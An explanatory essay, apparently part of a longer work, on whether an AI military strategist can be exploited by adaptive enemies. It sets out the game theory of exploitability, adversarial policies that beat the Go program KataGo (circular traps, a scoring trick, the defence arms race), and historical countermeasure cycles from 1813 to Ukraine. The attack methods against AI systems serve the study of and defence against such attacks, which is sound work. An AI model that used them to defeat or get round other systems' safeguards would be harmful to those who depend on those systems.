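*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Norris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a military planning problem with an enemy that reacts. The task is to place 20 assets, such as aircraft, fuel depots and maintenance crews, at five real bases in the Indo-Pacific before a war begins. A formula scores each placement, rewarding readiness and the share of bases in use and penalising upkeep costs. The data are synthetic, including the value of each base and the likelihood of each attack.

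The simulated enemy starts with a list of possible attacks and a probability for each. He has some chance, between 0 and 100 percent, of seeing where the planner has placed its assets. The higher that chance, the more probability he moves to the attacks that would hit the most assets. A naive planner places the assets to suit the original probabilities. A robust planner places them, calculates how the enemy would react, and places them again, repeating this until the placement stops changing or it has completed ten rounds.

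In one case, the planner began with a deceptive estimate that gave a 95 percent chance of no attack and a 5 percent chance of a near-certain hit on Kadena, the most valuable base. The naive planner put everything at Kadena. It scored 0.0623 when the enemy could see nothing, 0.0523 with a 25 percent chance of being observed, and 0.0224 with certain observation, 64 percent lower than when unobserved. The robust planner moved the assets to the second-best base and scored 0.0576 under certain observation. The enemy could exploit the naive planner by seeing where the aircraft were, without access to its software.

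The robust planner did only as well as the naive one when all the bases were equally threatened. Under two other threat patterns with certain observation, it scored less than half as much (0.0272 and 0.0256 against 0.0645) because its cycle of move and counter-move overshot. Norris and colleagues suggest replacing part of the method with a minimax calculation.

The evidence is weaker than the abstract implies. According to the abstract, significance tests validate all the findings, but the tests in the paper cover only the first experiment, which had no reacting enemy. The results with the reacting enemy come from one random starting position. That enemy only reweights attacks the researchers wrote in advance, so it can't invent new ones. The study demonstrates the mechanism well, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to real bases.

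In another experiment, a planner that prepared for much more hostile conditions kept 18 percent more of its force ready in the worst case than a less cautious planner, but the bases it used were on average about 11 percent less valuable. In a peaceful decade, the cautious planner would look slightly worse every year.

### If the strategist learns too

The ministers might reply that their strategist can also adapt, and in one setting theory strongly supports them. *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) analyses a simple way to play the same game many times, roughly by giving more weight to actions that would have done well so far. The player's average loss comes close to that of the best fixed strategy, whatever the opponent does. In the table, whatever mix of X and Y the enemy has used, at least one plan would have won 55 percent or more of the wars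 against it. So over enough wars, a strategist that learns this way will win at least about 55 percent, even against an enemy who studies it constantly.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about policy regret. Here the table stays the same in every round, so no early move can ruin later rounds.

Such a method needs many wars to give a useful guarantee. For two plans, a standard bound allows the average to fall short by up to √(ln 2 / 2T) over T wars. After 100 wars that is about 6 points, so the strategist is guaranteed an average of about 49 percent. After four wars it is 29 points, which leaves a guarantee of 26 percent, only a little better than the 20 percent that "always A" gets against Y. These figures also assume that after each war the staff can tell how the other plan would have done, but in practice they see only the result of the plan they used. Exercises and simulations can supply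 more rounds, but only against enemies the staff think of.

How the strategist learns also matters. Suppose it always uses the plan that would have had the best average chance of winning so far. Four wars against X have put A well ahead, and each war against Y closes the gap by as much as one war against X opened it. The strategist would therefore use A in four more wars, with a 20 percent chance of winning each. A longer run of success would make it slower to change. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) describes the general danger that an opponent who changes his play over time can use the long memory of many learning methods to steer them into bad responses.

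An enemy who knows the learning method can do even better. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an opponent who runs the same calculations as EXP3, a popular learning algorithm, and sets the loss for each action in proportion to how likely the algorithm is to choose it. The algorithm keeps losing at a steady rate, although it would have lost little by sticking to any one action.

The outlook is more hopeful when both sides learn gradually. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) showed that both players' policy regret stays small if both use stable learning methods with low ordinary regret. A method is stable if changing the last few moves a player saw would change its next choice only a little. They argue that a self-interested opponent is more realistic than one who exists only to cause regret. But the result doesn't cover an enemy who studies for years and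 then switches to Y all at once, because that isn't stable learning.

When a strategist learns a new policy, its past record no longer applies, just as it would not apply to a replacement model. How useful learning is depends on whether the strategist adapts faster than the enemy, which varies a good deal between real wars.

### Random choices and secrecy

A strategist that mixes its plans doesn't have to adapt faster than its enemy. In the table, mixing raises the strategist's chance of winning from 20 to 55 percent against an enemy who has studied it, but lowers the chance from 83 to 55 percent against the old kind of enemy. If the ministers could reliably estimate the probability of Y, they wouldn't need to mix. They would use A if Y were less likely than X and B if it were more likely. Mixing is useful when they can't trust their own guess because the enemy may have anticipated it.

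But the calculation needs the table, and nobody has one for a real war. The best poker programs of 2016 were attempts to compute such a mixture in a game with known rules and exact payoffs, and they were still more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying difficulty in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. Standard search methods like those behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, work very well when both players see everything, but they can't minimise exploitability when information is hidden. Methods designed for hidden information usually don't scale to games with very complex choices or more than two players. A war has hidden information, complex choices and usually more than two participants.

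A random choice also has to stay hidden until the enemy has committed himself. If the strategist randomly picks plan A and the bridging equipment then moves up to the border for two weeks, satellites will reveal the choice, and the enemy can prepare Y. There is a political obstacle too, because a minister who has to explain a defeat will not want to say that the staff picked the plan with a random number.

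Secrecy is easier to defend in public, and it has value. Johanson and colleagues thought that an opponent who didn't know a program's complete strategy in advance was unlikely to win as much as the best response to it would. But every war the strategist fights reveals part of its strategy. A spy could copy the rest without the state knowing, and the state would probably learn of the leak by losing the war. Exploitability measures how much the state could lose if an enemy learned the whole strategy, which is 35 points for "always A".

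### Enemies who have already tried

The third reply is that past enemies were competent, and some may have studied the strategist and tried to counter it. If they did and still lost, the record already includes the kind of test the critics want.

Failed attempts to beat a strategist are evidence that it has no serious weakness, but their weight depends on how good the attempts were. Suppose the ministers think their strategist is as likely as not to have a serious weakness. If a determined enemy has a 30 percent chance of finding such a weakness when it exists, four independent failures reduce the probability that it exists from 50 to about 19 percent. If each enemy had only a 10 percent chance, because he had a few weeks and no copy of the system, the probability falls only to about 40 percent.

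A failed attempt to exploit a strategist does not put an upper limit on how exploitable it is. Lisý and Bowling note that their own crude opponent can never win more than the best response would, so its winnings are only a minimum estimate of exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that nobody can compute the true figure in large games, since that would mean going through every possible course of play. They instead trained an opponent to search for weaknesses, and it learned to exploit a version of AlphaZero. Attacks on superhuman Go programs have since taken a similar approach. An AI that has withstood one such search might still lose to another that uses more computing time or a better method.

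Developers face the same problem when they choose training opponents. Li and colleagues warn that testing against unchanging opponents can fit a program to those opponents' particular flaws. Their system replaces the opponent with its current best program whenever the programs stop improving against the old one. This is a sensible precaution, but the new opponents all come from the same process and may share its weaknesses.

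The hypothetical cabinet can't make that reply, because none of the four defeated enemies had studied the strategist. The fifth enemy has studied it, and he can also learn from how the other four lost.

### When both sides can lose

All these calculations treat war as a zero-sum game between two players, but in a real war both sides lose people and money, both may prefer a settlement to a long war, and allies and neutrals have interests of their own. A 55 percent chance of winning does not limit the number of deaths or rule out a third state joining in.

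An enemy's best response is the one that serves him best, which may not be the one that hurts the strategist most. Suppose a strategist always chooses attack A, which defence Y would defeat and defence X would not. If Y means flooding the enemy's own farmland, he may prefer to use X and lose a province. Always choosing A would then be safer than its exploitability (its loss against the most damaging response) suggests, at least against an enemy who has something left to protect.

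Learning from past wars can also give enemies new ways to exploit the strategist. Suppose it has learned to offer generous terms soon after a breakthrough, because its four earlier enemies made peace when it did. A fifth enemy could start a war, give up some worthless ground and receive the same terms. The strategist would record another victory, and other neighbours would notice that they could gain by starting a war and losing it.

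*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) shows that in a repeated game, an opponent who faces a player with low ordinary regret can always get about as much as he would by committing openly to his best strategy. In some games, he can get more if the player uses one of a common class of learning methods. These games can't be zero-sum, because low regret in a zero-sum game holds him to the minimax value in the long run. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) recounts an auction example in which a seller can take the whole value of the goods from a buyer who bids by one of these learning methods, which is more than he could get from a buyer who thought ahead.

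One defence is a learning method with a stronger property called no swap regret, which means that no rule such as "whenever you used A, use B instead" would have improved its results by much. According to *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, this is enough to stop an opponent from gaining by changing his play over time. The 2025 paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can find the opponent's best plan in every game, and *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), which models an opponent who receives advice about the learner's algorithm, notes that the calculation can take a lot of computing. An enemy is therefore unlikely to exploit a strategist perfectly, but he only needs a plan that is good enough, and he may find one by studying four campaigns and trying the obvious alternative.

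## Superhuman game players beaten by simple counter-strategies

Researchers have run this kind of search against programs that play games far better than any person. The most thorough case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of it. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest Go program available to the public, and professionals practise with it. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo almost every time but lost to amateurs.

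Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose the superhuman Go program KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Some of them had earlier trained opponents to defeat simulated humanoid robots, but those robots performed below human level, so their failures might have come from a lack of skill.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

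KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position, and the program uses both to search through possible continuations before it plays. Researchers measure this search in steps, each adding roughly one position to those examined. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked, searching 4,096 steps per move, was already much stronger than the best human players. A similar program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

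The attacker started as a network with random settings that could not play Go. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When an ordinary program searches ahead, it assumes that its opponent would choose moves the way it does. The attacker instead queried KataGo's network for the moves that KataGo was likely to make. It could submit any position but had no access to the network's weights.

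An attacker that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo, which was available because the project publishes its whole training history. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a later version or let the frozen opponent search further.

The first weakness the attacker found in KataGo was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones in the area that KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree that those stones were lost and remove them, but under the computer rules on which KataGo had trained, it scored nothing for an area that still contained them. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won on points. The attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent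 as much computing as KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

### The circular trap

After retraining against the patched KataGo, the attacker found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then fills in the empty points around the ring. A person would notice the danger and could escape by capturing the small group inside. KataGo tends to play elsewhere until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

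In games it lost to such a counter-strategy, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before its stones were captured. A cabinet that relied on its AI strategist's stated confidence to detect trouble could get just as little warning.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explains how a person can set the trap and describes Wu's theory of why it succeeds. He thinks KataGo learned a way of counting the empty points around a group that works when the group branches like a tree but fails when it loops back on itself.

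Against the patched KataGo without search, the attacker won all 1,048 games. When KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, the attacker won 95.7 percent of games against the patched version and 97.3 percent against the original. At a million steps the attacker won 82 percent, and at ten million, which can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it won 72 percent. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million steps could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games when it examined about 2,400 times as many positions as it needed to outplay any human.

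Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo, and the attacker was a poor Go player. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. No ranking based on past results can fit all three of these outcomes. The hypothetical ministers might correctly judge the fifth enemy to be weaker by every ordinary measure than any of the four they have beaten, yet he could still have a plan that defeats their strategist.

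### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested their attacker, without further training, on two Go programs it had not played before. It won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but most amateurs would presumably not win any games against either program.

People did much better with the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used circular traps to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. A contributor to the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats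 AI* mentions a report that a 5-kyu player, an ordinary club-level amateur, also succeeded.

ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins against professionals therefore did not protect it against people who knew the trap. FineArt's case is more troubling for a state that relies on secrecy, because its developer, Tencent, has not published its code. Researchers found the weakness by training against an open program, and people then used it against FineArt. The programs probably share the weakness because their developers trained them in much the same way.

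### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes three attempts to fix this known trap, which has a simple answer.

The most direct defence was to train KataGo on the trap. In December 2022, Wu's project began starting a small share of KataGo's practice games (0.08 percent at first) from positions in which the trap was already under way. By the end of 2023, the original attacker no longer won at all. Tseng and colleagues then continued the attacker's training against the improved KataGo. In their introduction, they report a new win rate of 92 percent, achieved with 8 percent of the computing used for the defence. Their detailed results show lower win rates of 65 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move and 27 percent when it searched 65,536.

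Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that found a different weakness. It arranged the stones so that KataGo needlessly gave away two of its own and then could not legally recapture, because Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier position. That attacker won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 steps of search, enough for superhuman play, but it did less well when KataGo searched further. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, Tseng and colleagues had another circular attacker that beat the updated network in most games.

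Next they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. By the end KataGo beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. To imitate an enemy from outside this training, they then trained a new attacker from an early version of the original attacker, using less than 5 percent of the computing that the defended program had taken. It won 81 percent of its games against KataGo at 512 steps, but only 4 percent when KataGo had more time, at 4,096 steps. The defence did not hold against the attacker from the ninth round.

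| Target and attacker | Attacker's win rate at lower search | At higher search | Attacker's computing, as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of 2022, original circular attacker | 97% at 4,096 steps | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo of December 2023, retrained circular attacker | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo of May 2024, retrained again | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
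| KataGo after nine rounds, ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |

(The shares are estimates by Tseng and colleagues, who put the original attacker's at 10 percent instead of 14.)

The nine rounds also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. When the two versions played each other with equal search, the undefended one won 66 percent of the games. A state that hardened its AI strategist this way might likewise get a safer system with a weaker record.

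The remaining possible cause was the design of the network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore lose track of a large ring. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which can relate distant points directly. With enough search, the program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5 percent of games, and a retrained attacker won 78 percent even when the program searched 65,536 steps. Counting all its earlier training, the retrained attacker had used 4.7 times as much computing as its target.

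Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes this weakness, since a program that plays only opponents with its own strength and habits is under little pressure to explore unusual positions. The hypothetical strategist's training may have the same gap if its developers ran it mostly against copies of itself.

They also found that defending against a fixed attack is easy, but new attacks still get through. They suggest training against a far larger collection of attacks, or letting the defender keep learning while the attacker does.

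### Dota, StarCraft, Stratego and poker

Other games give less complete evidence. In April 2019 OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five, its program for Dota 2, a video game between teams of five. Over a few days the program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 percent. But the human teams had only those few days to study it, while KataGo's attacker trained for 545 million steps against a copy. OpenAI Five therefore earned its record against teams that mostly hadn't worked out how to beat it.

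DeepMind searched for weaknesses in AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, as part of training. It built a league of agents, including some called exploiters that were trained only to find ways of beating the main agents. The main agents then practised against the exploiters. This resembles the nine rounds in Go, but with many attackers at once. Wang and colleagues think such a population may be harder to exploit than a program trained by self-play, but would take more computing to train.

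They also point to methods that aim directly at an unexploitable mixture of plans. These methods now work in Stratego, a board game with vastly more possible courses of play than Go, in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. That is encouraging for war, where information is also hidden. But neither Go study tested the league or the Stratego methods against its own attacker, so their advantage is still a conjecture. Poker gives reason for caution, because its programs also aimed at such a mixture and still lost heavily to Lisý and Bowling's crude opponent.

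Search only partly protected AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the opponent trained by Timbers and colleagues won 90 percent of games against a copy of AlphaZero that did not search, and 65 percent when the copy searched 800 steps per move.

### KataGo and language models in 2025 and 2026

Developers have kept changing the networks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer that greatly cut the original circular attacker's success, although Tseng and colleagues note that it remained vulnerable. KataGo now offers transformer networks too, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still includes circular groups among the things that Go programs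 handle badly. A newer network's success against the old attacker is weak evidence of safety, because KataGo passed that test in 2023 and then lost to a retrained attacker.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had spent months studying the program. He began each game with two stones already on the board, a handicap worth about 18 points. Many experts had thought one win would count as a success, and Shin had put his own chance of winning at about 10 percent, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026).

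The press accounts describe Shin as knowing what KataGo was likely to do, and don't mention the circular trap. In the second game, KataGo opened with one of the long, intricate sequences that AI programs have made popular. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin answered more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. KataGo opened the third game with a move that Shin had often seen in practice. He said afterwards that the program doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind, and an opponent who knows that can play safely once he has a lead.

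Three games with a head start are weak evidence, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with that advantage. The commentator Park Jung-sang attributed the result instead to the ten years human players had spent training with AI. If he is right, training with strong programs made people better opponents for AI.

Language models have played war games against people, but those people have seldom tried to find the models' weak points. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior officers. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and the game's five turns covered about a day. The model's instructions gave each Russian institution a weight and raised it slightly in response to NATO's moves.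 For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 after an armed act.

The model shifted pressure between military, legal, economic and media actions and divided the allied players. But participants found that it increased the pressure whatever NATO did, and that its behaviour sometimes looked fixed in advance. A player who noticed this would know that a concession would gain nothing. Nobody in the game tried to use that knowledge, and Wolfe attributes the predictability largely to how her institute wrote the instructions, so the result shouldn't count against language models in general.

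### Enemies with few tries and no copy

A general trying to beat an AI strategist would be in a much worse position than the researchers who attacked KataGo. Their attacking program trained against a copy of KataGo that it could query freely and lose to any number of times. If each of the general's untested ideas had a 2 percent chance of working, and he could try one per war, he would need about 35 wars for an even chance of finding one that worked, and he would probably not survive the first few. The low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that practising against a similar system, without access to the real one, would not help him much either.

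Pelrine's results weaken this defence. Once someone has found and understood a weakness, exploiting it requires neither a copy of the system nor many tries, and the same trick may work on related systems. An enemy could get the idea from an ally, or from research on a commercial model with the same design as the strategist. The enemy would still have to recognise the idea's military equivalent, which is harder than recognising a ring of stones on another Go board.

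A strategist in war can also meet many more kinds of surprise than KataGo could. KataGo's opponent could only place a stone or pass, both sides saw the whole board, and the rules were the same ones KataGo had trained on. An enemy in war can hide his forces, use a weapon nobody has used before, or persuade a third state to join. Tseng and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make a program robust in a game as well defined as Go, they will probably find it harder in open-ended work. But Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

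War is also less repeatable than Go. The trap works in Go because KataGo makes the same kind of mistake nearly every time, and the stones always go where the attacker puts them. In war, an enemy may build his defence around one predicted mistake, only for a storm to delay the strategist's attack or a local commander to disobey the order that would have sprung the trap.

Human officers might also see what the strategist misses. Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not do substantially better by taking over some of its decisions. None of the Go programs they tested were human-robust, since an amateur can escape all of the traps. But their definition assumes an all-knowing observer who tells the person when to step in. Officers in a war have no such observer, and in the hypothetical state the cabinet had stopped overruling the strategist by the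 fourth war.

The Go experiments show that a system can be far better than its opponents and still have a simple weakness, so its superiority is not a reason to dismiss the danger that an enemy will find such a plan. The experiments don't show how likely that is.

### Training an attacker against one's own strategist

A state has access to its own strategist that its enemies lack. It can freeze a copy, train an attacker against it in simulated wars, and study the plans that win. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo constantly in its first three years, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses in that time. Their attacker found two. People could understand the weaknesses by studying the attacker's games, and officers could learn to recognise the equivalent in a campaign. The computing that the attacker needed also gives a rough idea of how much effort an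 attack would take for an enemy with a stolen copy.

The state learns much less when the attacker fails than when it succeeds. In the arms race, the attackers from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly against the KataGo versions they had trained against. But the attacker from the ninth round beat all three versions, so they had been vulnerable all along. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had merely become stuck during training. A developer who had stopped after any of those earlier rounds might have wrongly declared the problem solved.

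A single attacker tends to settle on the first method that works, so a careful state would train many attackers from different starting points. This takes a lot of computing. In the arms race, the attacker's side used 18 times as much as the defender's. Some faster methods train no attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which a system does badly and works on systems of any design. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a similar test for models that generate game moves, in which the tester always picks the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

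Every such search also runs inside a simulation, and some of its findings will result from faults in the simulation. The passing trick depended on a scoring rule that human players don't use. In Millennium Challenge, Kernan blamed the loss of Blue's fleet partly on where the software had placed the ships. Staff would have to check each discovery against what real forces can do. They would also miss any plan that the simulation doesn't allow, such as one using a weapon its programmers had not heard of.

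If the state then retrains the strategist to remove a weakness, the search for weaknesses has to start again on the new policy. That policy may also be worse at other things, as the hardened KataGo was at ordinary Go.

An attacker of this kind is also rewarded for defeating the strategist, so it looks for wars that the strategist loses. Training would steer it away from wars that the strategist wins for a purpose its state doesn't share, because the attacker loses those.

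## How enemies have adapted in real wars

Generals, unlike KataGo's attacker, have had no copy of their opponent to practise against, but some have still found answers to an opponent who kept beating them. This happened in Germany in 1813, in the Bay of Biscay in 1942 and 1943, in Ukraine since 2022 and in Iran in 2026. As far as is publicly known, no AI strategist planned any of these campaigns. The enemy found at least a partial answer in all four cases, so they show how adaptation works and how long it can take, but not how often enemies fail to adapt.

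### Napoleon and his marshals, 1813

Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia in 1812. He raised another within months, and in May 1813 he beat the Russians and Prussians at Lützen and Bautzen. The two sides agreed to an armistice in June. Napoleon's method was to force a decisive battle and command it himself, and the allies had just seen it work twice.

For the autumn campaign of 1813, Napoleon's enemies agreed to avoid fighting him in person. Each of their three armies would instead threaten the roads that carried his supplies and orders, and attack the forces under his marshals, according to History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813*. Bernadotte, who commanded one of the three armies, had been one of Napoleon's marshals himself.

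Fighting resumed in mid-August. On 21 August Napoleon tried to catch the Prussian general Blücher, who retreated. The next day Napoleon learned that the main allied army was about to attack Dresden. He turned back and left Marshal Macdonald with about 100,000 men to face Blücher, according to History of War's *Battle of the Katzbach, 26 August 1813*. Blücher beat Macdonald on 26 August. Marshal Oudinot had already lost at Gross Beeren, near Berlin. The allies then destroyed General Vandamme's corps at Kulm, and on 6 September Marshal Ney lost at Dennewitz.

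Napoleon won at Dresden. Napoleon & Empire's *Battle of Dresden* puts his losses at around 10,000 men and the allies' at around 38,000, although they clearly outnumbered him. In two weeks he had won the one major battle he commanded while his subordinates had lost four, so anyone who judged him only by his own battles would have seen no decline. Rickard (2017), in *War of Liberation 1813*, describes how Napoleon kept rushing east to support Macdonald until all three allied armies met around Leipzig. They defeated him there in October.

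The allies agreed on their plan ten weeks after Lützen and won at Leipzig three months later. They corrected the plan along the way. On 4 September the Austrian staff officer Radetzky presented his proposals for the next operations. The proposals included a critical review of the battles of Dresden, Kulm and the Katzbach, according to Theatrum Belli's *Leipzig 1813*.

The plan doesn't fully explain the allies' success, because Austria joined them on 12 August and brought many more troops. The marshals might also have lost to any competent enemy. *Failure in Independent Tactical Command*, a study of the defeats of Oudinot, Macdonald and Ney, accepts that factors such as lack of talent contributed but doesn't treat them as the main cause. It finds from Napoleon's correspondence that he gave them adequate guidance, and from their conduct that they understood his way of war.

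A state could run a copy of its AI strategist at every headquarters, so an enemy could not look for an army that lacked its advice. But the enemy could still avoid the kind of war the strategist wins, and attack something the strategist doesn't control, such as an ally's ports.

### Aircraft and U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, 1942–43

After Germany conquered France, its submarines, the U-boats, crossed the Bay of Biscay from French ports to reach the Atlantic convoys. They were slow under water and had to surface regularly to recharge their batteries, and British aircraft hunted them when they did. *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue, 1990) gives monthly figures for flying hours, sightings and sinkings, which make this the best-measured of the four cases.

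By December 1941 U-boat crews had learned to surface only at night. British aircraft carried a radar that could find a submarine in the dark, but the radar lost it in the last mile of the approach. Humphrey Leigh, a squadron leader working outside official channels, solved this by mounting a searchlight under a bomber. Aircraft with his light and an improved radar officially began night patrols in June 1942.

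The Germans already had one of the radars that aircraft used to find U-boats, taken from a bomber that crashed in Tunisia, so they knew what to listen for. They adapted a French receiver, called Metox, to warn a U-boat when a radar was near. The U-boat could detect the radar before the aircraft detected the U-boat, because the signal only had to reach the submarine, while the aircraft needed the echo to return. U-boats began using Metox in the late summer of 1942, and most had it by December.

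The British responded in early 1943 with a radar that used a wavelength of about ten centimetres, which Metox could not detect. Adding up McCue's monthly figures gives the following results.

| Period | What was new | Flying hours | Sightings per 1,000 hours | Average number of U-boats in the bay | U-boats sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 1942 | Night radar with searchlights | 13,650 | 8.9 | 5.1 | 3 |
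| October 1942–January 1943 | German warning receivers | 15,230 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 1 |
| February–July 1943 | Ten-centimetre radar | 33,150 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 27 |
| August–December 1943 | U-boats stay submerged, later with better receivers | 34,000 | 1.8 | 8.4 | 10 |

The number of U-boats in the bay also changed, so a fairer measure divides the sighting rate by that number. On that measure, British success fell by about 73 percent after the warning receivers arrived and by about 80 percent in the last five months of 1943. Crews made 98 sightings in 5,350 hours in May 1943, but seven in 7,000 hours in August.

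Both German recoveries came as the nights grew longer, which would have made U-boats harder to find anyway. McCue adjusted the figures for the season and found that seasonal changes didn't fully explain the swings. The aircraft had also done well in the first five months of 1942, with 12.5 sightings per 1,000 hours, but they flew only 3,050 hours. McCue suspects that decrypted German messages secretly guided some of the patrols that January.

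#### Why the second answer took longer

The Germans needed about three months to begin countering the first night radar and at least five to counter the second. Their air force recovered a ten-centimetre radar from a crashed aircraft almost as soon as the British introduced it, but six months passed before anyone connected it with the loss of submarines. In the meantime the Germans suspected an infrared detector and gave the U-boats a special paint, which made them easier for radar to detect. A new receiver, Naxos-U, was meant to pick up the ten-centimetre signal but was so insensitive that it detected nothing, which persuaded them that no such radar was in use. A British prisoner claimed that the aircraft were homing in on Metox itself. In early August Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, ordered all of them by radio to stop using it.

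He had more success with changes of conduct. In April 1943 he ordered the U-boats to cross on the surface by day and fight back with anti-aircraft guns, and in June he had them travel in groups. The British responded by flying in loose formation, so that a crew that found a group could call in the others. Dönitz then ordered the U-boats to stay under water as much as possible, and sightings collapsed. A working version of Naxos did not arrive until October. (Part of the collapse came from his decision in August to recall some boats and send others along the Spanish coast.)

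McCue calculates that staying submerged did more lasting harm to the British search than German innovations did on average. The tactic required only an order, with nothing new to manufacture. But it also made the crossing much slower, and U-boats couldn't sink merchant ships while they were crossing the bay underwater. The patrols were therefore still protecting convoys in months when their crews saw almost nothing. Counting only sightings would have missed that benefit, just as counting only victories can miss the losses suffered in winning them.

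#### How long an innovation lasted

McCue also estimated that, on average, a new radar or countermeasure helped its own side at once, lost that effect after one to two months, and then slightly hurt that side. He concluded that an innovation important enough to change the contest came about every five months. The pattern behind that figure, based on 25 months of data, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

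Countermeasures were not the only reason these gains faded. McCue suggests that crews may become overconfident in new equipment or stop making the extra effort they made when it was introduced. Dönitz had to order maximum submergence twice, although he had never withdrawn the first order. An AI strategist's good plan can likewise become less effective because the officers carrying it out grow careless.

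### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the same sequence of measure and countermeasure, but much faster. Many guided shells steer by satellite signals, and pilots usually fly small drones over a radio link. Jammers drown out both signals with noise. Guided shells that Western states sent to Ukraine became much less accurate once Russia learned to jam them, and Ukraine has jammed Russian drones.

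Neither side publishes dependable hit rates, so how far results fell is hard to determine. Russia claimed that its Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, had hit 77.7 percent of its targets by mid-2024. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, repeats the figure but notes that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the failures.

The length of the cycle is clearer. When operators report that the Lancet has too little range or a weak radio link, its maker, ZALA, responds within weeks, according to Ruzic. Ukraine's Brave1 programme also moves commercial technology into combat within weeks, and software developers work close enough to the front to send out updates during the fighting. Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to use. If a countermeasure takes six weeks, for example, more than 40 could appear during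 a five-year programme. Britain's minister for defence readiness has called for cutting procurement from six years to two, which would still leave time for about 17.

Developers on both sides have tried to end drones' reliance on the radio links that jammers attack. Ukraine's Bumblebee drone uses AI to steer itself through the last part of an attack, when jamming the pilot's radio would otherwise save the target. Bumblebees had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, each giving Russia another chance to recover and study one. Russian specialists who examined captured Bumblebees praised the quality of the parts and warned their own side that the technology would prove effective.

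#### Lies aimed at machines

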